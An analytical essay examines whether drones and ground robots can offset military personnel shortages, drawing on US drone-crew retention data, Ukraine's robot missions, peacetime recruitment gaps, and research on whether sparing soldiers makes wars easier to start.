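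For years the Air Force couldn't fill its drone posts. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that in September 2019 it had 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 funded positions, a gap of 20 per cent, and 919 sensor operators for 1,277, a gap of 28 per cent. Reluctance to join explains only part of this. Between 2015 and 2019 the Air Force met on average 95 per cent of its recruitment target for pilots and 88 per cent for sensor operators. The number of pilots rose by 45 per cent from August 2015 to September 2019, but positions rose almost as fast, so the gap hardly changed.

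Keeping people was harder. Around 2015 a general told senators that only about 30 per cent of pilots trained solely on drones planned to stay and take the retention bonus, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looming RPA Operator Crisis*. Of those eligible, 47 per cent actually took it in 2016 and 63 per cent in 2017, after the Air Force had raised the maximum bonus from $25,000 to $35,000 a year. By 2019 the share had fallen to 53 per cent, compared with 75 per cent among drone pilots who had previously flown crewed aircraft. Some pilots stay without taking the bonus, so these figures understate retention.

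Extra pay seems to have influenced new sensor operators more than experienced ones. After the Air Force introduced special pay and re-enlistment bonuses, the share of first-term operators who re-enlisted rose from 42 per cent in 2017 to 64 per cent in 2019. Among those on their third or later term, it rose from 83 to 85 per cent. Senior operators told GAO that the payments were too small to affect their decisions. A senior leader at one base said contractors were paying two to four times the military wage.

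GAO also held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators, and many of their complaints could apply to other jobs with night shifts. Shifts changed every five to eight weeks, and participants in 12 groups said they struggled to get enough sleep. In 13 groups, participants said shift work had harmed their family or social lives. One participant described destroying their body clock to spend time with their children. Participants in 12 groups also said they liked being able to affect combat every day, so the mission still appealed to people who were put off by the working conditions.

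The shortage has since eased. By June 2024 the Air Force had begun giving crews regular periods away from combat, which GAO attributes to reduced requirements and high retention. Drone pilots are still eligible for the 2026 retention bonus of up to $50,000 a year, but the bonus increases went mainly to fighter, bomber and U-2 spy plane crews, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Offering Bonuses up to $600K for Aviators* (2026). People were evidently willing to keep flying Reapers once the Air Force demanded less of them.

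### Exhaustion and post-traumatic stress

An Air Force survey reported in 2011 found high stress in nearly half of Predator and Reaper pilots. In a separate Air Force study that year, which GAO cites, the causes of stress that operators named most often included long hours, staff shortages, changing shifts, remote bases and badly designed workstations, but not killing.

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have flashbacks, avoid reminders of a traumatic event and stay constantly on edge. In 2014 the Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues reported that 4.3 per cent of 1,084 drone operators had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of troops returning from deployment. The rate in drone operators' medical records is below 1 per cent. It may be lower than the reported rate partly because operators hide their symptoms, since a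 diagnosis can end a flying career.

Returning troops had also faced physical danger, so pilots of crewed aircraft make a closer comparison with drone pilots. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used military health records from 2003 to 2011 and found that 8.2 per cent of 709 drone pilots and 6.0 per cent of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft had received a mental health diagnosis or counselling. The rates were similar after they adjusted for age, length of service, deployments and previous mental health problems.

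*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review by the Chinese military doctors Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), claims that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops. However, its main supporting figure comes from a study in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within two years, below the usual 10 to 18 per cent for combat troops. The review suggests that operators may go undiagnosed because their lives were not under threat. That is possible, but the current American diagnostic criteria do count repeated exposure to distressing details through a screen if it happens at work.

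### Does distance make killing easier?

Moral injury is lasting distress at having done or allowed something one believes to be wrong. A person can suffer it without having been in danger. It isn't a formal diagnosis, so it may not appear in medical records.

Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that people find it easier to kill the further they are from their victims. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, warned that drones could encourage a "PlayStation mentality". But many drone crews think that watching someone for hours makes killing him harder. One of GAO's participants said that an F-16 drops its bombs and leaves, whereas with the Reaper "we watch who we employ weapons on" and then look at the bodies.

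The two claims can both be true, because a person may fire without much hesitation and feel terrible about it for years. The Air Force has published no count of strikes that crews declined, so there is no direct measure of how readily they fire. By March 2019 its drones had flown 4 million combat hours without any reported wave of refusals. That suggests most crews were willing enough, though reports of refusals would not include a sensor operator who quietly asked for another job.

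There is more evidence about how crews feel afterward. In 13 of the 14 focus groups, participants said that seeing or causing violence had a negative psychological effect, although that doesn't mean 13 in 14 crew members were affected. Xue and colleagues report that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only do surveillance, while rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ much. Both kinds of crew work far away and watch screens for hours, so the extra guilt probably comes from killing, even at a distance.

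The case that long observation makes things worse is weaker. F-16 pilots also kill from a distance but usually see much less of their victims. If watching did great harm, drone pilots should have had clearly more diagnoses than pilots of crewed aircraft, but Otto and Webber did not find this. However, their records cover problems of every kind and could easily omit guilt that a pilot never mentioned to a doctor.

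In 10 of the 14 groups, participants also said that they or other crew members had taken the job without realising what it involved, including killing. An Air Force study in 2010 had predicted that some candidates would turn the job down if they knew. If the Air Force told candidates earlier, it would probably recruit fewer of them, but it would lose fewer after paying for their training.

### When the operator supervises

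Supervising an autonomous weapon changes what the operator can blame himself for. He hasn't chosen the target or fired, but he may have been able to stop the attack. Moral injury includes distress at what one allowed, so he could suffer it because he didn't intervene. *Conscientious Centaurs*, by US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander, explores how operators may become morally "enmeshed" in teams of people and machines (Alexander, 2025).

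An operator who controls six drones would probably know less about the people his weapons kill than one who controls a single drone. If he divides his time equally, he can watch each for at most ten minutes an hour, and might never see a target before the attack. This should weaken any attachment that comes from long observation. He would also have to answer for the mistakes of all six machines, including some he had no realistic chance to prevent.

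Surveillance crews are partly comparable to people who supervise autonomous weapons, since both watch violence they don't commit. Xue and colleagues describe emotional exhaustion in these crews and helplessness when they can't intervene. A supervisor who can stop the weapon might feel less helpless but more guilty. No published study appears to have measured moral injury in such supervisors.

Supervising autonomous weapons may not make recruiting easier either. The Australian cadets were much warier of fully autonomous robots than of ones that a person controlled.

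## Can machines make up for a shortage of soldiers?

Ukraine is the best test, because it is severely short of infantry and sends robots to the front every day. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units often have only 50 to 60 per cent of the people they should have, and cites analysts who put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000.

A robot can take over a task without any soldier leaving the front, since the man who used to carry the ammunition may go back to his trench. Commanders can also pull soldiers back without the army needing fewer of them, if those soldiers then steer robots from a cellar several miles away. Most of Ukraine's figures are for tasks done by robots. There is much less evidence on how many soldiers have left the front, and hardly any on how many the army no longer needs.

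### Counting robot missions

Most of Ukraine's ground robots are small tracked or wheeled vehicles that take supplies to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. Conventional vehicles can no longer make these trips in many places because Russian drones attack them. *Robots at work* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that supply and evacuation missions rose every month from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports a record 31,398 in October, about a thousand a day.

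All these numbers come from the ministry, which takes them from DELTA, the army's battlefield information system. The ministry's release, *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), gives a total of nearly 24,500 for the first quarter, and the monthly figures add up to 24,543. Some reports gave lower totals. Levytska (2026), in *Number of ground drone missions on battlefield rose to 9,000 in March*, cited the ministry for about 21,500. That was probably an early count or a slip, because it would leave only about 4,900 missions for February, when the ministry counted 7,960. RBC-Ukraine reported that President Zelensky spoke of more than 22,000, which is low but consistent with the ministry's total.

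Robot use has grown, though the count of missions may exaggerate how fast. Units earn equipment points for these missions as well as for strikes, so they have a reason to log every trip. The number of units operating ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026). Units averaged 64 missions each in January and 61 in May. The whole increase in recorded missions therefore came from additional units, some of which may have used robots before without recording it.

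Orders for robots, which don't depend on what units log, have also grown. The ministry contracted for more than 22,000 in roughly the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

### How many soldiers' work is that?

Zelensky said that robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times in three months, a figure that counts every mission. It would be accurate only if someone would have died on each mission without a robot.

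The labour saved is easier to estimate. A ground robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to Censor.NET. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who runs robotic systems for the Da Vinci Wolves regiment, says one robot can carry more than about ten soldiers can, according to The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* (2026). The Third Army Corps used robots to move 4,500 tonnes in just over 18,000 missions in its first year, as Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*. That averages about 250 kilograms per mission, which is within Censor.NET's range.

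If each of October's missions replaced ten soldiers who would have spent a day carrying the load on foot, a thousand missions a day would replace the work of 10,000 soldiers. This is a generous estimate, since it leaves out the robots' own staff, yet it is only about 3 per cent of the shortfall of 300,000. But those 10,000 would have been walking through some of the most dangerous ground in the war, so the casualties avoided may matter more than the labour saved.

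RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) is more sceptical that robots save labour. It argues that they do not drastically reduce the number of personnel required, because people operate them remotely, although the operator survives if the robot is destroyed. The saving depends on what the robot replaces. One driver in a pickup truck can move at least as much as a robot, so replacing the driver with an operator saves no labour. Replacing ten soldiers on foot saves a lot, but those soldiers were walking because drones had made the truck too dangerous, so part of the saving just recovers labour the army had lost because of drones.

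Robots have taken over most deliveries in some units. They handle up to 90 per cent in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). In the 3rd Assault Brigade, monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tonnes in January 2025 to 300 tonnes a year later.

These robots still need many operators. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Machines instead of people* calls trained operators a "systemic need". Bidochko describes a mission near Pokrovsk in March 2026 in which a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away. If someone has to steer the whole way, a mission like this takes up an operator's entire shift.

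Software has begun to do some of the driving. A robot belonging to the Khartiia corps travelled almost 20 kilometres by itself along a preset route, RBC-Ukraine reports. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser and built a 3D model of it. Operators evidently still had work to do, since the soldiers said the software let operators focus less on steering and more on mines and drone ambushes.

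In late August the Achilles brigade tried similar software on a route planned to take 17 hours, according to Novynarnia's *Бійці "Ахіллеса" випробували в бою наземні роботи зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). The manufacturer, TENCORE, called this the world's first operation with ground robots under AI control, but the same claim has been made for Khartiia's mission. Developers are still working on robots that can move without an operator, a radio link or GPS. If they succeed, one person could look after several robots, which would save much more labour.

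### Robots in place of infantry

Robots that replace soldiers often carry supplies rather than fight. Bidochko reports that combat makes up only 2 per cent of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade. Vladyslav Sobolevskyi, an adviser to the Third Army Corps, which includes the brigade, told Euromaidan Press that 30 per cent of the corps' drones take part in offensive actions. Both figures could be right, since Sobolevskyi was counting machines and Bidochko was counting tasks. A supply robot may make many trips, while a robot that blows itself up performs only one task.

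The brigade's robot unit, NC13, was responsible for most of the famous cases. In summer 2025 it took a Russian position in the Kharkiv region using only ground robots and drones, and two Russian soldiers surrendered to the machines. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko of CNN that nobody had fired a shot. According to The Week, one robot carrying 30 kilograms of explosives drove into the position and blew up while others waited nearby. The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026) reports that Ukraine had earlier lost soldiers trying to storm the same trench.

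NC13 also says that its robots have carried out 164 assaults that would otherwise have taken 2,300 soldiers, and that the army would have expected to lose half of them. Outlets including the Bulgarian business site Money.bg (2026) have repeated this claim. The 2,300 figure is an estimate of how many infantry the assaults would have needed, about 14 per assault, not a count of soldiers the army moved to other work.

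The estimate also counts the same soldiers many times. If a squad of 14 loses half its members in each assault, it needs seven replacements before the next one. Over 164 assaults, the squad would need 14 + 163 × 7 = 1,155 people, about half of 2,300. Even that figure is too high, because a commander who expected to lose seven soldiers each time would have ordered far fewer assaults. Robots allowed NC13 to attack more often than it could have persuaded infantry to attack, or than it could have sustained the losses.

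Soldiers still have to move in after robots attack. Antena 3's *Ucraina pregătește „armata roboților”* (2026), citing the Kyiv Independent, reports that even after the best-known robot assaults, Ukrainian units don't treat ground as taken until soldiers are standing on it. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, notes that ground robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can.

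In late 2025, a Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun, reportedly held a forward position for 45 days. The Third Army Corps called this Ukraine's first fully robotised defensive operation, Money.bg reports. The robot reportedly needed servicing and ammunition every 48 hours. This spared soldiers from occupying the position between visits, but people still had to keep the gun loaded and an operator had to fire it. The robot's maker, DevDroid, has since added software that spots people and vehicles at longer range, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes as an aid to operators. Most ground robots last only about a day, according to The Star, before soldiers must change the batteries or hold the ground themselves.

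The Third Army Corps' commander, Andrii Biletskyi, wants to go much further, replacing about a third of the corps' front-line infantry with ground robots by the end of 2026 and eventually 80 per cent along the 150 kilometres of front that it holds. (Euromaidan Press gives the end of 2027 for the first goal, but Reuters and Money.bg both give 2026.) The corps has published how many missions its robots have carried out, how many tonnes they have moved and how many wounded they have evacuated, but apparently not how many infantrymen have been withdrawn. In September Reuters still described replacing a third of the infantry as something the corps wanted to do.

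Biletskyi also says that infantry now performs just 10 per cent of the tasks it did before drones became a constant threat. If he is right, machines have already taken over or eliminated most infantry tasks. Yet his corps, which believes in robots more than any other, still has no infantry to spare, and his deputy, Kyrylo Berkal, wants absent soldiers back so that Ukraine can counterattack.

According to Livingstone, drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery have already replaced infantry in many cases, and in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. That is one person for every 400 metres or more, which would have seemed absurdly few before the war. Machines clearly help so few people hold the front, but the infantry shortage came before the machines, and Russian soldiers still get through the gaps.

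Other Ukrainians are more cautious. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded the armed forces until 2024, warns that technology can't yet replace people on a large scale. The Week quotes the Kyiv Post's view that the army is expanding its robot fleet mostly to "support troops not replace them".

### Fetching the wounded

Soldiers want robots to work for evacuation more than for any other task, but the results vary enormously. At least one Ukrainian battalion reported that its robots had failed to reach wounded soldiers in four out of five cases, according to The Week. At that rate, a unit needs an average of five attempts to reach one wounded soldier. If the attempts are independent, all five will still fail about a third of the time.

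Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* describes an early operation in which Ukrainian forces used about four robots to evacuate a single soldier. Bidochko describes another soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots were lost trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre trip. At Money.bg's prices of $10,000 to $30,000 each, the six lost robots cost between $60,000 and $180,000. The army would presumably much rather lose six robots than one team of stretcher-bearers, but each failed attempt still leaves the wounded soldier without help.

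The 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Across the whole front, RBC-Ukraine puts the share at no more than 0.3 per cent. That looks too low, because the Third Army Corps alone evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers by robot in its first year. If those 600 were 0.3 per cent of the total, Ukraine would have carried out 200,000 medical evacuations that year, and more once other units' robots are included. Zelensky put the number of wounded at 380,000 for the first three years of the war, an average of about 127,000 a year. RBC-Ukraine's figure may be out of date, or may count each stage of a wounded soldier's journey separately. Either way, most wounded soldiers still leave the front on foot or in vehicles with a driver.

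Robots that prevent casualties also reduce the shortage indirectly, because the army needs fewer replacements. For example, an infantry force of 100,000 that loses 4 per cent of its people every month needs 4,000 replacements a month. If robots prevent a quarter of the losses, it needs 1,000 fewer each month, or 12,000 fewer a year, even though it has as many posts to fill as before. For Ukraine, this may well be a larger benefit than the labour saved on deliveries. Nobody outside the Ukrainian army can check this, because the army doesn't publish casualty rates for units with and without robots.

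### Russia's robots and Fedorov's plan

Russia uses ground robots too. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them between January and 23 November 2026, including a monthly peak of 511 in August (Fraza, *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів*, 2026). The ministry says specialists checked each hit on video. The count is one side's claim, and it would also rise if Ukrainian pilots got better at finding robots, so it doesn't reliably show how many Russia has. But Russia could hardly have lost so many without using them on a large scale.

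Whether robots favour the smaller army depends on how many the larger one builds. If 100 soldiers face 300 and each side adds 100 robots that can each do a soldier's work, the smaller side is outnumbered two to one instead of three to one. If the larger side adds 300 robots, the ratio is three to one again. Russia has more money and factories, so Ukraine can't rely on staying ahead.

Mykhailo Fedorov argues that this danger is a reason to move faster. Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister in July 2026 after a clash with the head of the armed forces (AP, *Tech innovator and old guard general are focus of Ukraine's political crisis*, 2026). In September Fedorov announced an "Army of Robots", a private venture that would include an investment fund, its own companies and a research programme. He wants humanoid robots to gradually take over the most dangerous physical work, while other robots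 scout, lay mines and defend positions.

Fedorov has set a deadline of six months from the launch for the first confirmed combat result by a humanoid robot, which Antena 3 describes as killing an enemy soldier. Within twelve months, he wants robots to do the most dangerous part of an assault without infantry, according to 24 Kanal's *"Армія роботів"* (2026). NC13's assaults arguably meet the second goal already, so achieving it may not prove much unless the robots can also hold the ground they take.

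Some Ukrainian developers doubt the value of legged robots and argue that wheeled or tracked ones would be steadier, cheaper and easier to mass-produce, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports. Humanoids may have one advantage in trenches, on stairs and at doors, which people built for human bodies and where wheeled robots fail. Nobody has yet shown that a humanoid can clear a trench under fire. Fedorov told the Washington Post that Ukraine must get the technology first and help to write the rules afterwards, because its survival is at stake.

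### Countries short of recruits in peacetime

Armed forces at peace lose few people to enemy fire, so a robot that spares soldiers a dangerous walk barely reduces the number of recruits they need. To manage with fewer people, they have to automate everyday jobs such as guarding fences and running ships.

| Country | Target | Actual strength | Gap | What it plans to automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
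| South Korea | 500,000 | About 450,000 (July 2025) | 10% | Border surveillance; more drones and robots in army units |
| Japan | About 247,000 | About 220,000 (March 2025) | 11% | Ships with smaller crews; coastal defence by drones |
| Germany | 260,000 by 2035 | About 184,000 (end of 2025) | 29% | Surveillance with AI; attack drones |

South Korea is short of soldiers mostly because fewer children are being born. Its armed forces shrank by a fifth in six years as the number of 20-year-old men fell to about 230,000. If all of them served the army's standard 18 months, South Korea would have 230,000 × 1.5 = 345,000 conscripts at any time, and it would need at least 155,000 career soldiers to reach its target. About 238,000 children were born in 2024, roughly 120,000 of them boys. When those boys reach 20, the same calculation gives 180,000 conscripts. South Korea could keep conscripts for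 longer or call up women, but either would be very unpopular, which is a large part of why machines are appealing.

The border with North Korea shows how hard it is to automate even guard duty. South Korea has put cameras and sensors along the fence and wants AI to analyse the pictures so that fewer soldiers have to stand watch. In November 2020 a North Korean man climbed over without setting off the alarm, and investigators blamed a loose screw in a sensor. On 1 January 2022 the same man climbed back. This time the alarm worked and cameras recorded him, but the soldiers who went to check found nothing wrong. Others replayed the video but watched the wrong few minutes because the recorder's clock was inaccurate. Better software might well have recognised him, but people would still have had to fix the screw and go out to catch him.

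The defence ministry also plans to train conscripts to use drones as routinely as they use rifles, under the slogan "500,000 drone warriors". The slogan suggests that the ministry expects drones to make each soldier more useful but not to reduce the number of soldiers it wants.

Japan relies entirely on volunteers, and in the 2023 financial year it recruited only about half as many as it wanted. It has gone furthest of the three in designing equipment around the shortage. Its Mogami-class frigates have crews of about 90, roughly half as many as comparable older ships. The navy planned to rotate four crews among three ships, which would take 120 people per ship, still fewer than the older ships' crews. The spare crew would also give tired sailors time ashore, which the first Littoral Combat Ship's crew badly lacked.

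Japan also plans to build SHIELD, a coastal defence system of aerial, surface and underwater drones, by March 2028. The 2026 budget includes about 100 billion yen for it. The government has presented uncrewed weapons as essential partly because Japan's population is ageing and its forces are understaffed. It is uncertain how many fewer personnel Japan will need with SHIELD, because people will have to store, maintain and launch the drones along a very long coastline.

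Germany's gap is the largest mainly because it raised its target. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government decided it needed many more soldiers as well as more machines. It is buying attack drones from the German companies Helsing and Stark, and is developing an AI surveillance system for its new brigade in Lithuania. These systems give the army more firepower and better information, but the government has not lowered its staffing target because of them.

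Germany is trying to fix its shortage of soldiers mostly with pay and pressure. Since January 2026, men turning 18 have had to fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, and volunteers can earn about €2,600 a month before tax. Service is still voluntary, but if too few people sign up, parliament can vote to make it compulsory for some men.

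## Does sparing soldiers make wars easier to start?

A government that struggles to find soldiers also has to consider how voters will react if many soldiers die. Casualty aversion is the public's reluctance to support military operations that may kill its own soldiers. If machines do the dangerous work, leaders may face less of this reluctance and go to war more readily.

### The argument from Kant

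Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). In a republic, he wrote, citizens must consent to a war, and they will hesitate because they would have to fight in it, pay for it and repair the damage. A monarch who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunts, so he can declare war for trivial reasons. Kant also wanted states to abolish standing armies eventually, partly because he thought hiring men to kill or be killed uses them as machines.

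The modern argument starts from the same premise, that citizens resist wars in which they or their relatives may have to fight. Remotely operated and autonomous weapons put fewer soldiers at risk, so leaders face less resistance, and some will start wars they would otherwise have avoided.

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps made this case about drones in *Drone Warfare* (2014). They call this a moral hazard, a term from insurance for taking more risks because someone else bears the losses. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, quote their view that a president with drones can look strong on defence "without responsibility for body bags coming home". Kaag and Kreps fear that leaders will no longer need the public's permission to fight.

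Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues extend the argument to autonomous weapons in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024). They accept for the sake of argument that these weapons won't harm more civilians than soldiers do, but think that more frequent wars could outweigh the lives saved in each one. If machines halved the deaths per war and countries fought three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. They want armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield. They argue from political incentives and don't test whether wars would become more frequent.

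Reducing the losses from war doesn't have to make war more likely, because countries can still bargain. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. The first country's losses from fighting would be worth 20 and the second's 10. The first expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least 30. The second expects 50 − 10 = 40, so it will give up at most 60. Both would rather accept a deal that gives the first country between 30 and 60 than fight.

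If drones cut the first country's costs to 5, it will hold out for at least 45, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 45 and 60. A peaceful deal is still possible, but if the second country offers 40 because it thinks the first is still afraid of losing soldiers, the first will fight. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why drones could make conflict more likely.

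### Do people resist wars they might have to fight?

There is good evidence that personal exposure to a war affects support for it. In December 1969 the US government drew birth dates at random to decide which young men it would draft first. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker later compared men who had been preparing for college, and found that those whose birth dates made them more likely to be drafted had turned more strongly against the Vietnam War. Because the dates were drawn at random, the risk of being drafted probably caused the difference.

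Risk to relatives seems to matter too. Eoin McGuirk, Nathaniel Hilger and Nicholas Miller studied votes in Congress during the conscription-era wars of the twentieth century. Legislators with sons of draft age were less likely to support conscription than those with daughters of the same age, and their support rose again once the sons were too old to serve. These were real votes, but they concerned conscription, and a legislator can oppose the draft and still support a war.

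Deaths and injuries also reduce support once a war has begun. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties increased tenfold. On that pattern, support falls as much when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Machines would therefore help a leader most by preventing the early losses.

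Walsh and Schulzke's book reviews several researchers who think Mueller's account is too simple. James Burk found that Americans became more willing to fight in Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks there, and that support for the intervention in Somalia had dropped before the 1993 battle that killed eighteen soldiers. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that people tolerate casualties much better when they expect to win. Charles Hyde calls casualty aversion a myth, but he also found that senior officials believe in it. A leader who expects a backlash may avoid a war even if the public would tolerate the losses.

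The end of the draft freed most Americans from having to fight long before armed drones appeared. Active-duty forces are now about 0.4 per cent of the population. In a country with a volunteer military, machines can remove the risk only for volunteers and their families. They would make a bigger difference to families in South Korea, which still conscripts most young men.

### Experiments with drones

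Walsh and Schulzke recruited 3,784 Americans through an online labour market in January 2015 to measure how much drones change support for using force. Each participant read an invented news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The story had twelve versions, one for each combination of method (drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops) and purpose (fighting terrorism, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings or protecting a government from its internal enemies). About 300 participants were randomly assigned to each version.

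Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They also supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four purposes, but the difference was small, about as large as the usual gap between men and women. Drones got more support than crewed aircraft except for stopping mass killings, where readers preferred crewed aircraft.

The 2018 book added two experiments with representative samples. In one, 1,000 Americans each compared five pairs of attack plans. The plans varied in method, target, aim, chance of success, risk to civilians and international support, but did not mention American casualties. People were less likely to choose a plan that used ground troops than one that used drones. Whether a plan used crewed aircraft or drones made no significant difference. A high risk of civilian deaths put people off more than ground troops did,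 and a good chance of success also mattered more than the method of attack.

In the other experiment, another 1,000 people read that the United States planned to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen, again with drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. They rated their support on a seven-point scale. After adjusting for age, sex, party and similar traits, Walsh and Schulzke found that reading about ground troops rather than drones multiplied the odds of giving the fullest support by 0.72. Odds are the ratio of yes to no, so the probability fell by less than the 28 per cent they describe. If 40 per cent of people fully supported the drone strike, for example, the odds would fall from 40 to 60 to about 29 to 60, and 32 per cent would fully support the ground attack. The effect was somewhat larger among 1,202 people from the online labour market, where the same 40 per cent would fall to about 30.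 Crewed aircraft again made no significant difference.

In the stories, drones put no American personnel at risk and the militants probably couldn't hit aircraft. These details may have prompted readers to think about casualties, although the experiment with pairs of plans gave a similar result without them. American aircrews have also faced few serious air defences in recent decades, so the public may see bombing as safe whether or not anyone is aboard. The difference between drones and crewed aircraft could matter more against an enemy that regularly shot down aircraft.

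Walsh and Schulzke also tested the moral hazard argument, which holds that drones make people reckless, by varying whether a peaceful alternative was available. Reading about drones did not make people readier to attack when diplomacy might still work, and the pattern was roughly the same for drones, crewed aircraft and ground troops.

These experiments are good evidence that drones don't greatly increase public support for starting an attack, though an advantage of eight points could still matter to a president facing an evenly divided public. The experiments are less informative about long wars, because they use invented scenarios in which no soldiers have died yet. The declines in support that Mueller found came as losses mounted. A campaign without losses might keep its support for years, so drones could do more to prolong wars than to make them easier to start.

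### Support for a weapon is not support for a war

Surveys about autonomous weapons mostly ask whether the weapons are acceptable. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons at first, but only 27 per cent did when the weapons protected American troops and outperformed remotely operated ones. Opposition evidently depends heavily on what people think the alternative is. But the 21-point drop reflects both advantages, so it doesn't show the effect of sparing soldiers alone.

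For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Respondents in every country gave the lowest rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Its average rating still fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5, which doesn't fit a scale from 1 to 7.) Respondents would probably have rated a weapon used for attack even lower.

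Jungherr and colleagues found that people who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive of its military use, as were people readier to accept war in general. The second finding may complicate Kant's argument, because people may support these weapons because they already accept the use of force. The researchers surveyed people only once, so their data can't show whether a new weapon would make anyone more willing to fight.

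Neither study asked people whether their country should start a war. Someone can want the army to have the safest weapons available if war comes and still vote against a politician who wants to start one. Many soldiers also accept such weapons under certain conditions without being more in favor of war.

### The costs that remain

Taxpayers still pay for a war that spares soldiers, although governments can hide some of the expense by borrowing. Kant objected to war loans because they made wars too easy to start. Civilian deaths also reduce public support, as the experiment with pairs of attack plans showed. A separate study by Walsh found that people are more sensitive to these deaths when the attacker uses precision weapons. But the deaths restrain a government only if the public learns who died, which is harder when there are few soldiers or journalists on the ground.

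Retaliation is harder to assess, because a government can lose little when its machine is destroyed, yet the machine can still do something that demands a response. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, used war games to study the loss of machines in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). National security professionals played through a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, which was a drone in some games and had a crew in others. Players who had lost a drone retaliated less, which suggests that drones can keep a clash from growing even if they make governments more willing to risk one.

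Two real incidents in 2019 fit this pattern. In June, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone and that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. In December, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, the United States bombed the militia it blamed. The incidents differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

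Lin-Greenberg's games are about the side that loses a drone, but a side whose people are killed by a drone has reason to retaliate. In January 2020 an American Reaper killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad without endangering a pilot. Five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq, and more than 100 American troops suffered brain injuries. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker opponents who can't kill soldiers on the battlefield to turn to terrorism and assassination. If they are right, machines will shift some of the danger from soldiers to civilians at home, who may then become more cautious about war or angrier and more eager to fight.

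### What governments have done

Historical records avoid the artificial choices of surveys, but they rarely show what would have happened without drones. American drone strikes in Pakistan rose from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010, according to the think tank New America. Walsh and Schulzke note that President Obama expanded the campaign after promising to bring troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan, and that Congress barely objected. He probably would not have sent soldiers into Pakistan 122 times in a year, but Pakistan's opposition was an obstacle as well as the fear of casualties. Pakistan's government tolerated drone strikes more easily than ground raids. When American commandos raided a Pakistani village in September 2008, Pakistan protested so fiercely that the United States largely stopped such raids.

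Libya provides more direct evidence, because American officials explained their reasoning. US law requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In June 2011 the Obama administration argued that its part in the bombing of Libya, which by then included drone strikes, did not amount to hostilities. It said that there were no American ground troops, and no American casualties or serious threat of them. The low risk to its own personnel helped the administration continue an operation that Congress had not approved. However, many of the aircraft had crews, so the argument depended on the low risk to those crews as well as on the use of drones.

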